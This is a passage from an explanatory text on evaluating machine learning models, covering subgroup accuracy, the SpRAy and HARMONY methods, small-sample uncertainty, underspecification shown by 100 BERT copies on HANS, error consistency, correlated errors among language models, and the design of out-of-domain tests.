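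The records may not label the groups that matter for the intended use. A hospital that wants to find untreated collapsed lungs needs the accuracy for X-rays without drains, even if someone has to mark the drains by hand. In the earlier web-search example, queries like "youtube" would be worth scoring separately.

Another approach is to read through the model's errors and look for something they have in common. To compute the accuracy for a candidate group, such as "X-rays without a drain", you need to find all the items that fit it, including those the model got right. You also need to confirm the result on new items. Because you chose the group by looking at errors, its accuracy on the original items will tend to look worse than it really is.

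### Searching for subgroups with an algorithm

With thousands of items, an algorithm can do some of the sorting. Lapuschkin and colleagues published one called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, in 2019. It groups images by the parts that the network relied on. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Make a heatmap for every image. One way is to start from the network's output score and divide it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed. Repeating this layer by layer gives every pixel a share of the score.
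2. Shrink the heatmaps. This step is optional, but it saves time and can make the result more stable.
3. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The strength of the link between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ can be $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for similar maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The setting $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls.
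4. Turn the links into coordinates. With $S$ as the table of link strengths and $D$ as a diagonal matrix of each map's total, compute $L = I - D^{-1}S$ and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each heatmap gets one coordinate from each eigenvector, and strongly linked heatmaps end up close together.
5. Divide the points into clusters, either with a standard clustering algorithm or by eye on a two-dimensional plot.
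6. Have someone who knows the subject look at each cluster, work out what its heatmaps have in common and judge whether that is a sound basis for the answer.

A tester can then compute accuracy in each cluster. SpRAy can find a shortcut even where the network makes no errors.

SpRAy worked well on Squares, where the cue is simple and fills most of the image. On the smiling faces, it put 30 images into a minority group that had 10 members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. For blond hair, Delzer and Bender could not get usable groups because the images tended to cluster by background colour instead of gender. Some of the tissue images clustered by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The background colour and the black bar may be real shortcuts that nobody had looked for, but the researchers had no labels to check this. They also drew most of the usable clusters by hand, after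 many attempts, and knew which cue they hoped to find. Someone without that knowledge would probably do worse.

### HARMONY

A benchmark may have dozens of subgroups, and a reader may simply want to know whether its total is a fair summary of them. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called HARMONY for this. They first divide the benchmark into $k$ subdomains by clustering questions for which a language model gives similar probabilities to possible next words. The clustering method is closely related to the one in SpRAy. With $w_i$ as the size of subdomain $i$ and $a_i$ as the model's accuracy there, they compute

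$$\mu = \sum_i w_i a_i, \qquad K_i = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\right)^2\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i K_i}{\sum_j w_j K_j}$$

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the aggregate accuracy. The factor $K_i$ is 1 for a subdomain whose accuracy equals the aggregate and shrinks as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by $b$. The last line is the entropy of the shares $p_i$, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. HARMONY is high when many subdomains of similar size have accuracies near the aggregate.

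Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, and found that it varied substantially between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, which raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks that started with high HARMONY, such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). It often changed by a statistically significant amount on those that started low, such as PubMedQA (biomedical research). The researchers had removed more questions from the low-HARMONY benchmarks, but the pattern held when they removed the same share from each. Overall accuracy on a low-HARMONY benchmark therefore depends more on how many questions of each kind its creators happened to include.

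HARMONY is harder to interpret for a single model. If a model has the same accuracy in two subdomains, HARMONY is 1 when the subdomains are equal in size but only 0.29 when they make up 95% and 5% of the benchmark, even though the overall accuracy is exactly right for both. HARMONY also reflects little of how large the gaps are, because $b$ grows with the typical spread of the accuracies. For three subdomains of equal size, accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% give a HARMONY of 0.98, and so do accuracies of 40%, 65% and 90%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend using HARMONY in addition to subdomain results, which are the better place to start when they are available.

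### Few items and many comparisons

Splitting a test set leaves fewer items for each estimate. If a model gets 45 of 50 items right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50} \approx 4.2$ points, and the 95% interval is roughly 82% to 98%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 79% to 96%.

If the model gets 0 of 50 items right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be correct. We can still estimate an upper limit on the true accuracy. If the true accuracy is $a$, the probability of 50 wrong answers is $(1-a)^{50}$, which falls to 5% at $a \approx 5.8\%$, so the true accuracy is probably below 6%. Fifty items are enough to detect a complete failure but not to distinguish 85% accuracy from 92%.

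Some of the evidence for uneven performance rests on very few questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, scored lower than the larger Qwen3-14B on a college physics test (58.8% against 69.6%) but higher on its electromagnetism questions (83.3% against 66.7%). Electromagnetism made up 5.9% of a test of about 100 questions, so the smaller model got five of six right and the larger one four of six. A difference of one question is too small to show which model is better at electromagnetism. The smaller model's results on two other subdomains are more informative. It got 12 of 12 questions right in solid-state physics and 2 of 17 in a mixed group on physical phenomena, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce.

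Measuring accuracy in many small subgroups also tends to make the worst one look worse than it is. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 subgroups with 50 items each. The lowest measured accuracy will be about 81% on average. If a tester checks each group for a difference from 90% at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Dividing the 5% by the number of groups corrects for this, but it widens the confidence interval for a group with 45 of 50 items correct from about ±8 to ±13 points. Retesting the lowest-scoring group on new items is better still.

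Measuring a subgroup's accuracy to within ±3 points takes about 385 items if the accuracy is near 90%. If the subgroup makes up 1% of all inputs, a random sample would need about 38,500 items to include that many. A test set with extra items collected from the subgroup can be much smaller, but the aggregate must then use each subgroup's real share of inputs as $w_g$ instead of its share of the test set.

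Small groups also make it harder to choose a model reliably. Delzer and Bender's validation sets had only two images from each minority group, except for the follicles, so the accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right 40% of the time will get both images right in 16% of cases, so among many candidates some will look perfect by luck. In one version of the blond-hair task, the researchers had to choose which layer of the network to remove the gender cue from. Layer 1 looked best on the validation set, but layer 6 did best on the test set. Removing the cue at the layer they chose raised average group accuracy only from 76.2% to 77.1%.

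### Groups nobody thought of

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups chosen for the evaluation. Gourabathina and colleagues note that the relevant groups can change after a model is deployed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, new variants, vaccination and earlier infection created kinds of patient that did not exist when the first models were trained and tested.

Training for the named groups does not protect the others either. Ordinary training weights every group by its size, named or not. Group DRO counts only the named groups, so the loss in an unnamed group does not directly affect the result. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any set of groups contains at least one for which, when it is omitted, either the ordinary model is already optimal by Group DRO's standard for the remaining groups, or some model that is optimal by that standard does worse on the omitted group than the ordinary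 model. They do not claim that every omitted group suffers.

Developers can't list every group in advance, but they can save the model's result for each test item along with what they know about the item's source. If a doctor later suspects that the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, someone can label which patients had one and compute the accuracy for those who didn't from the saved results, without running the model again.

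## Comparing models that have the same score

Two models trained by the same program on the same data can behave very differently on inputs from a new source, even if their accuracy is similar overall and in every subgroup checked. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable because the test results don't distinguish them. Finding out whether they are interchangeable requires comparing their outputs on each test item and then testing them outside the training domain.

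### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to see how much they would differ. BERT is a language model that Google trained on a large amount of text, and fine-tuning means training it further on a particular task. The task here was natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs.

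All 100 copies began with the same BERT weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and went through the same examples three times. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that the researchers put on top of BERT to turn its output into one of the three answers.

The copies' accuracies all fell between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of these pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs and all 100 were wrong on 526, some of which arguably have wrong labels.

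McCoy and colleagues then ran the copies on HANS, a challenge set, meaning a test set built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS covers three shortcuts that a model could easily pick up from MNLI:

| Shortcut | Answer "entailment" whenever | A case where this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
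| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

HANS has 30 kinds of item. The shortcuts give the right answer on 15 of them and the wrong answer on the other 15. The only possible answers are entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would get 50% right.

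Where the shortcuts work, the copies averaged between 96% and 99%. Where the subsequence and constituent shortcuts fail, the averages were 5% and 13%, and no copy did better than 24%. The copies differed most on the items where lexical overlap fails:

| Kind of item | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0.0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
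| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction ("the doctors and the lawyer") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

In a swapped item, the model has to decide, for instance, whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". One copy got every swapped item wrong and another got about two thirds right, although their in-domain scores were at most 1.2 points apart. The standard deviation across copies was 17 points. Chance alone could produce a spread that wide only if the test had about five items, and HANS has far more of each kind.

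Even the best copy was only modestly better than guessing on swapped items, so none of the 100 reliably distinguished subject from object. Every copy failed almost completely on passives, so a developer who had trained just one would have discovered that weakness. But that developer could have reported anything from 0% to 66% on swapped items, and might have attributed the result to BERT's design when it was due to chance.

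### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give a general account of such results. They call a training pipeline (the data, the network design and the training procedure) underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same held-out performance in the training domain. This matters only if the models behave differently elsewhere, because then arbitrary details, such as the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random-number generator), determine which behaviour the developer gets.

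Even without underspecification, a network can fail outside its training domain because it relies on a shortcut that improves in-domain accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, so the most accurate in-domain model had to use them. We would expect every copy trained on those images to have the same fault. If only some copies have a fault, the others avoid it without losing in-domain accuracy, and the developer can look for a way to obtain one of those.

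D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by retraining models with small changes, usually just a new seed. They checked that in-domain performance stayed nearly constant, then measured how much the models varied on harder tests. In one case study, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On the most heavily pixelated images in ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images with artificial damage, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on images with altered brightness, so the variation depends a good deal on the kind of shift.

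The copies had similar accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. Their average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. But two copies gave different answers to 51% of these photographs, compared with 16% of the ordinary ImageNet images.

Another case study used the hospital records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, a model estimated each patient's risk of acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 versions, using five random seeds for each of three types of network unit. They scored the versions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model detects more cases with fewer false alarms. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a normalised scale.

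The models might have used hospital routine as well as the patient's condition. Doctors usually order a broad set of blood tests in the morning and order extra, narrower ones for patients who need closer watching, so the timing of a test is a clue. The researchers shifted the recorded times of day, and in a second version also removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Both changes lowered the models' scores and spread them further apart. Of two models that differed only in their seed, one was much more sensitive to the changes, and most of the decisions that flipped in one model were for different patients or times than those that flipped in the other.

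The changed records are an imperfect test of reliance on routine. Kidney function varies somewhat over the day, and the removed tests contain some medical information, so even a good model could lose some accuracy. But this loss of information doesn't explain why the changes affected two copies of the same model so differently.

### Why a larger in-domain test does not settle the choice

A bigger test set from the same source would only measure in-domain accuracy more precisely. The copies hardly differ in that, so it would not show which one is best.

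Suppose one in 1,000 in-domain items has its subject and object swapped. If two copies are otherwise equally accurate, one that gets 66.2% of these items right will beat one that gets none right by 0.07 percentage points overall. If the copies disagree on about 7% of items, as the BERT copies did, a paired test would need about 1.2 million items to detect this difference four times out of five. The result would show only that one copy is very slightly more accurate, not why. If swapped items never occur in the training domain, an in-domain test can't detect the difference, however many items it has.

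D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which the disease spreads and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts can determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta = 0.3$, $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$, $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 and fit the early counts equally well. But 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help tell the two pairs apart, while more accurate counts from the same weeks would not.

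Comparing neural networks that have the same score requires tests outside the training domain, because in-domain scores often predict the results of those tests poorly. When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with a larger model, they trained five base models from different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times. The rank correlation between in-domain accuracy (MNLI) and out-of-domain accuracy (HANS) was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.27, so picking the fine-tuned model with the best MNLI score would have been little better than picking at random for accuracy on HANS.

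### Error consistency

Error consistency measures how far two models are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies imply by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compute it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

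The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is what two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would reach if their errors were unrelated. Correcting for expected agreement is necessary because two accurate models agree on most items whatever rules they follow.

If both models are 90% accurate, the expected agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. On 1,000 items, two possible results are:

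| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 810 | 180 | 10 | 82% | 0 |
| Mostly shared errors | 880 | 40 | 80 | 96% | (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.78 |

If models A and B from the animal-picture example made unrelated errors on ordinary backgrounds, their kappa would be 0, which would suggest that they work differently.

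Two models can reach the maximum kappa of 1 only if they are equally accurate. A model with 90% accuracy and one with 80% can agree on at most 90% of items, which limits their kappa to about 0.62. Kappas are therefore best compared between pairs of models with similar accuracies.

Kappa also needs an error bar. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that several earlier studies left it out. The paper recommends the bootstrap, which recomputes kappa on many new sets of items, each drawn at random from the original set with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the kappa of 0.78 above, the interval is about ±0.07 with 1,000 items and ±0.17 with 160.

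Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image networks with people who had seen the same pictures. The pictures included ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The highest kappa between two networks, 0.793, was for two quite different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

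A low kappa is good evidence that two models work differently, but a high kappa is weaker evidence that they work the same way, because different procedures can produce the same answers. A high kappa also shows agreement only on the kind of items tested. The BERT copies' average agreement of 93.1% implies an in-domain kappa of at least about 0.74, yet some of them differed by 66 points on swapped items.

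### Similar learning and sampling noise

Other experiments suggest that trained networks are more alike than the BERT result might suggest. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained collections of networks from different random starting points, including one collection of 27 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They recorded which items each network got right throughout training. At almost every stage, nearly all the networks in a collection got a given item right or nearly all got it wrong. If the networks had learned independently, roughly the same share of them would have got each item right.

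Networks also learned the items in much the same order when the researchers trained them on different random parts of the data. Networks of different designs began with the same items, and the more powerful ones then learned others. The pattern disappeared on artificial datasets that the researchers had built for the purpose, and a different learning method, AdaBoost, learned the items in another order. The similarity therefore seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data. It also weakened outside the training domain, where the 27 ResNet-50 copies agreed less as the test images became less like the training images.

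Differences between copies' in-domain scores can also be mostly noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the seeds that scored well had not produced better networks.

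To separate real differences from noise, Jordan estimates the variance of the networks' accuracies in the population behind the test set:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{test}} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{test}}$ is the variance of the test scores across runs, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get item $i$ wrong. The sum is the variance we would expect if a run's errors on different items were independent. Only the variance beyond that counts as real variation. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the test scores was 0.15 points, and the estimated real standard deviation was 0.033 points.

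Most of the 1.2-point range among the BERT copies' in-domain scores was probably noise as well. Given how often pairs of copies disagreed, independent errors alone could put the best and worst of 100 copies about 0.9 points apart.

Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and distribution shift. Training was unstable when he fine-tuned BERT-large 1,000 times on a small dataset, and the real standard deviation was about 2.1 points, compared with 0.2 for the smaller BERT-base. Under distribution shift, the real standard deviation among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet rose from 0.034 points on the ordinary test images to 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. These results fit well with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that copies with almost equal in-domain accuracy can differ noticeably elsewhere.

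### Correlated errors among language models

Language models often give the same wrong answers, even though different companies use different training data and designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choice.

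Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. So a buyer who chooses several of the best models from different companies may still get many of the same errors from them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more plausible than others, and a wrong answer key will make several good models look wrong in the same way. Two later papers tried to account for these effects. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.83, depending on the method. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5%.

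*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, and adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed this. Between a leading judge and an open-weight one, however, the correlation was only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found strongly shared patterns in one group of models, but a correlation of just 0.12 between its Claude and Gemini models. Shared errors are therefore common, but they can't be assumed for any particular pair of models.

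It is still unclear why different models make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists shared training data, overly literal reading and unstated conventions in the human labels as possible causes of those it found, but its data could not distinguish between them.

Shared errors limit how much you gain by asking several models. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 real models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so agreement among the models was a poor sign of correctness. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*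 (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

Kappa can miss some differences between models because it counts two wrong answers as agreement even when the answers are different. For multiple-choice tests, it also helps to report how often two models choose the same wrong option. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes a measure called CAPA. As Kim and colleagues describe it, CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option.

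### When to expect agreement and when to expect divergence

Models trained with the same pipeline usually have nearly equal in-domain accuracy, and small differences between their scores are mostly noise if training is stable. The models also tend to make the same errors on natural data, since the same items are hard for all of them. They can still disagree on a fair number of borderline items, which matters to the people affected by those decisions.

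How much copies of a model differ outside the training domain depends on how strongly the training data favour one rule over others. If the data strongly favour a shortcut, all copies will probably learn it and fail together, as the BERT copies did on passives. If several rules fit the data about equally well, copies may follow different rules or mixtures of them, and their scores will vary widely on a test where those rules give different answers. Even similar scores on a new domain do not rule out that the copies follow different rules, as the ObjectNet results show.

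It is safer to assume that language models from different companies share errors, especially if the models are about equally good. This is a reason to measure how much their errors overlap before relying on a second model to check the first.

### A procedure for comparing models

The procedure below is for a developer who can retrain the model.

1. Train at least ten copies that differ only in their random seed. The lowest and highest of ten results will on average enclose about 82% of the results that the pipeline could produce, compared with 67% for five copies and 90% for twenty. If one copy in ten has a serious fault, a set of ten will miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 copies to bring this down to 5%.
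2. For every copy and every item, save the answer itself, the probability the model gave it, the correct answer, and the item's source and subgroup. Save the seed and settings of each copy too. A record of right and wrong alone is enough for kappa but can't show whether two models made the same mistake.
3. Compare the in-domain scores using Jordan's formula, or check whether the copies that do best on one half of the test set also do best on the other. If they don't, ignore the ranking.
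4. Compute kappa for each pair, with a bootstrap interval, and the share of joint errors on which both gave the same wrong answer. Do this separately for in-domain and out-of-domain items.
5. Run all copies on tests that reflect the intended use, and report the lowest, average and highest accuracy for each kind of item. Apply Jordan's formula here as well, because small groups of items produce wide spreads by chance.
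6. If the copies differ, choose one by its results on the tests that matter for the intended use, and test it again on new items, since the best of ten scores is likely to be partly luck.

For large language models, ten full training runs are usually too expensive. Repeating only the fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the spread in results will probably be too narrow, because D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed of the original training matters too. Someone who buys a finished model can't retrain it, but can save its answers and compare them with other models' answers to the same items. Those results describe the model they bought, and another model trained by the same pipeline could behave differently.

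## Choosing or building an out-of-domain test

A developer who has ten versions of a model, all with 90% accuracy, needs a test on which their results might differ. The developer can collect new data, use data from another hospital, blur the existing images, or edit the existing questions by hand. These tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. It is best to choose a test only after deciding which change the model will face in use, so that the test includes that change.

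Every input outside the training set is new to the model, so any boundary between in-domain and out-of-domain data is partly arbitrary, as Spratling (2023) points out in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*. Similarity to the training images is a poor guide to difficulty. Two photographs of the same object from different angles can differ in almost every pixel and both be easy to classify, while an alteration too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer.

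### Which change matters

The inputs $x$ and labels $y$ in the training data come from a joint distribution, which we can write in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Four kinds of change matter in practice, although they overlap:

- The inputs change, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A new scanner gives tissue slides a different tint, for example, but a tumour is still a tumour. Here $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ does not.
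- The label frequencies $P(y)$ change. A pneumonia detector moves from a hospital ward, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, to a screening clinic, where 2% do.
- The relation between input and label, $P(y\mid x)$, changes. A website tightens its rules, and comments that its moderators used to allow now count as abusive.
- The mix of subgroups changes. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises land use in satellite images and gets 55.3% right in the Americas but 32.8% in Africa. If Africa's share of the images rose from 10% to 50%, accuracy over the two regions would fall from 53% to 44%.

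Some of these changes may not show up in accuracy. Suppose the pneumonia detector catches 90% of cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. Its accuracy is 90% both on the ward and at the clinic, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 79% to 16%. In the website example, testers would need to label comments under the new rules, because comments labelled under the old rules would not reveal the problem, however many they collected.

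The list also assumes that the possible answers stay the same. A wildlife camera in a new country may photograph species that the model has no label for. Spratling recommends testing both whether a classifier can reject such inputs and whether it correctly classifies familiar kinds of object.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (Hu, Sang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the drop in accuracy can depend on the way the test data differ from the training data. The researchers trained six types of network to tell men from women in photographs, treating hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the test photographs had hair colours that were absent from training, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When hair colour was a clue to gender in training but the link changed in the test, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, far below the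 50% expected from guessing, so the networks must have relied heavily on hair colour. The researchers deliberately made these links extreme, and they did not test changes in label frequencies or in the meaning of the labels.

### Repeating the original collection

The mildest test is to collect a new test set in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, whose rebuilt test set was mentioned earlier, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* For ImageNet, they took pictures uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same years as the originals. They paid online workers to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers chose ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes so that the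 selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, but some older ones lost far more. Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

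$S$ is the original test set, $D$ is the population it was drawn from, and $S'$ and $D'$ are the new test set and its population. The first bracket contains any advantage from years of tuning models on the original test set. The second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is the sampling error of the new set.

Sampling error can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new pictures it is at most about one point. Tuning to the old pictures is also an unlikely explanation, because the newest models should have gained the most from it, and their lead should then shrink on new pictures. Their lead grew instead, with each extra point on the original set coming with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. (This comparison would not detect tuning that raised all the original scores by a similar amount.) The remaining explanation is that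 the old and new pictures come from different populations, even though the researchers who collected the new ones tried hard to avoid this.

### A harder test or a different domain?

A new test set may simply contain harder items. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, removed wrong labels by hand, and changed only the rule for choosing pictures:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
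|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten pictures per class that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points, so a tester could report a large drop, a small drop or a gain using only correctly labelled pictures from Flickr.

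Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matched set's pictures were less clear than the originals, so the comparison was not as fair as it had seemed. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. ImageNet's creators had already thrown out the unclear pictures, but the Flickr pool still contained them, so a high count was more likely to be luck for a Flickr picture than for an ImageNet one. Similarly, if you flip every coin in a large pile ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time, and you can't tell them from two-headed coins without flipping them again.

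Engstrom and colleagues describe a simplified model of this effect. If $n$ workers see each picture, a share $n/(n+\alpha+\beta)$ of the new set follows ImageNet's distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest follows Flickr's, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the Flickr pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new set would follow Flickr's distribution. When they showed each real picture to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points, and so that about 70% of the drop came from pictures that were less clear to people too.

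Harder items can also explain why the order of the models barely changed. In a model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration, every picture has a difficulty and every network has a skill $s$. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, raising $\mu$ by 0.5 lowers a 90% score to 82% and a 75% score to 63%. Both networks lose accuracy, the weaker one loses more, and neither has switched to a worse rule. A broken shortcut would usually change the order, because networks that rely on it would drop further than the others, unless they all rely on it equally.

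But "harder" often means "harder for a model with this training". Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, scored each picture in CIFAR-10 and three newer sets with the same classes by how uncertain a group of ten networks was about it. The score was the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, averaged over the course of training. The newer sets had more high-scoring pictures, which accounted for most of the lost accuracy. These pictures included aeroplanes without visible wings or tails and objects in unusual colours. They are hard for the networks partly because the training data have few like them, so difficulty here cannot be fully separated from distribution shift.

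A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the same items to people. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and found that the new pictures hardest for the networks were not much harder for people than the originals. The tester can also train a model on data from the new domain. If that model does well there, the task is feasible and the original model failed because of the shift.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, report results that allow this check. One task is to recognise what a person is doing from video and sound recorded in three kitchens. A network trained on the other two kitchens got 57.5% right in the first kitchen and 60.7% in the third, while a network trained in the test kitchen itself got 60.2% and 76.8%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points in the third kitchen but only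 2.7 in the first, which is hard even for a network trained there (or has too few training clips).

### Data from another real source

The most direct test of a model is a labelled sample from the place where it will be used. If you don't know where that is, the next best test is data from several other sources.

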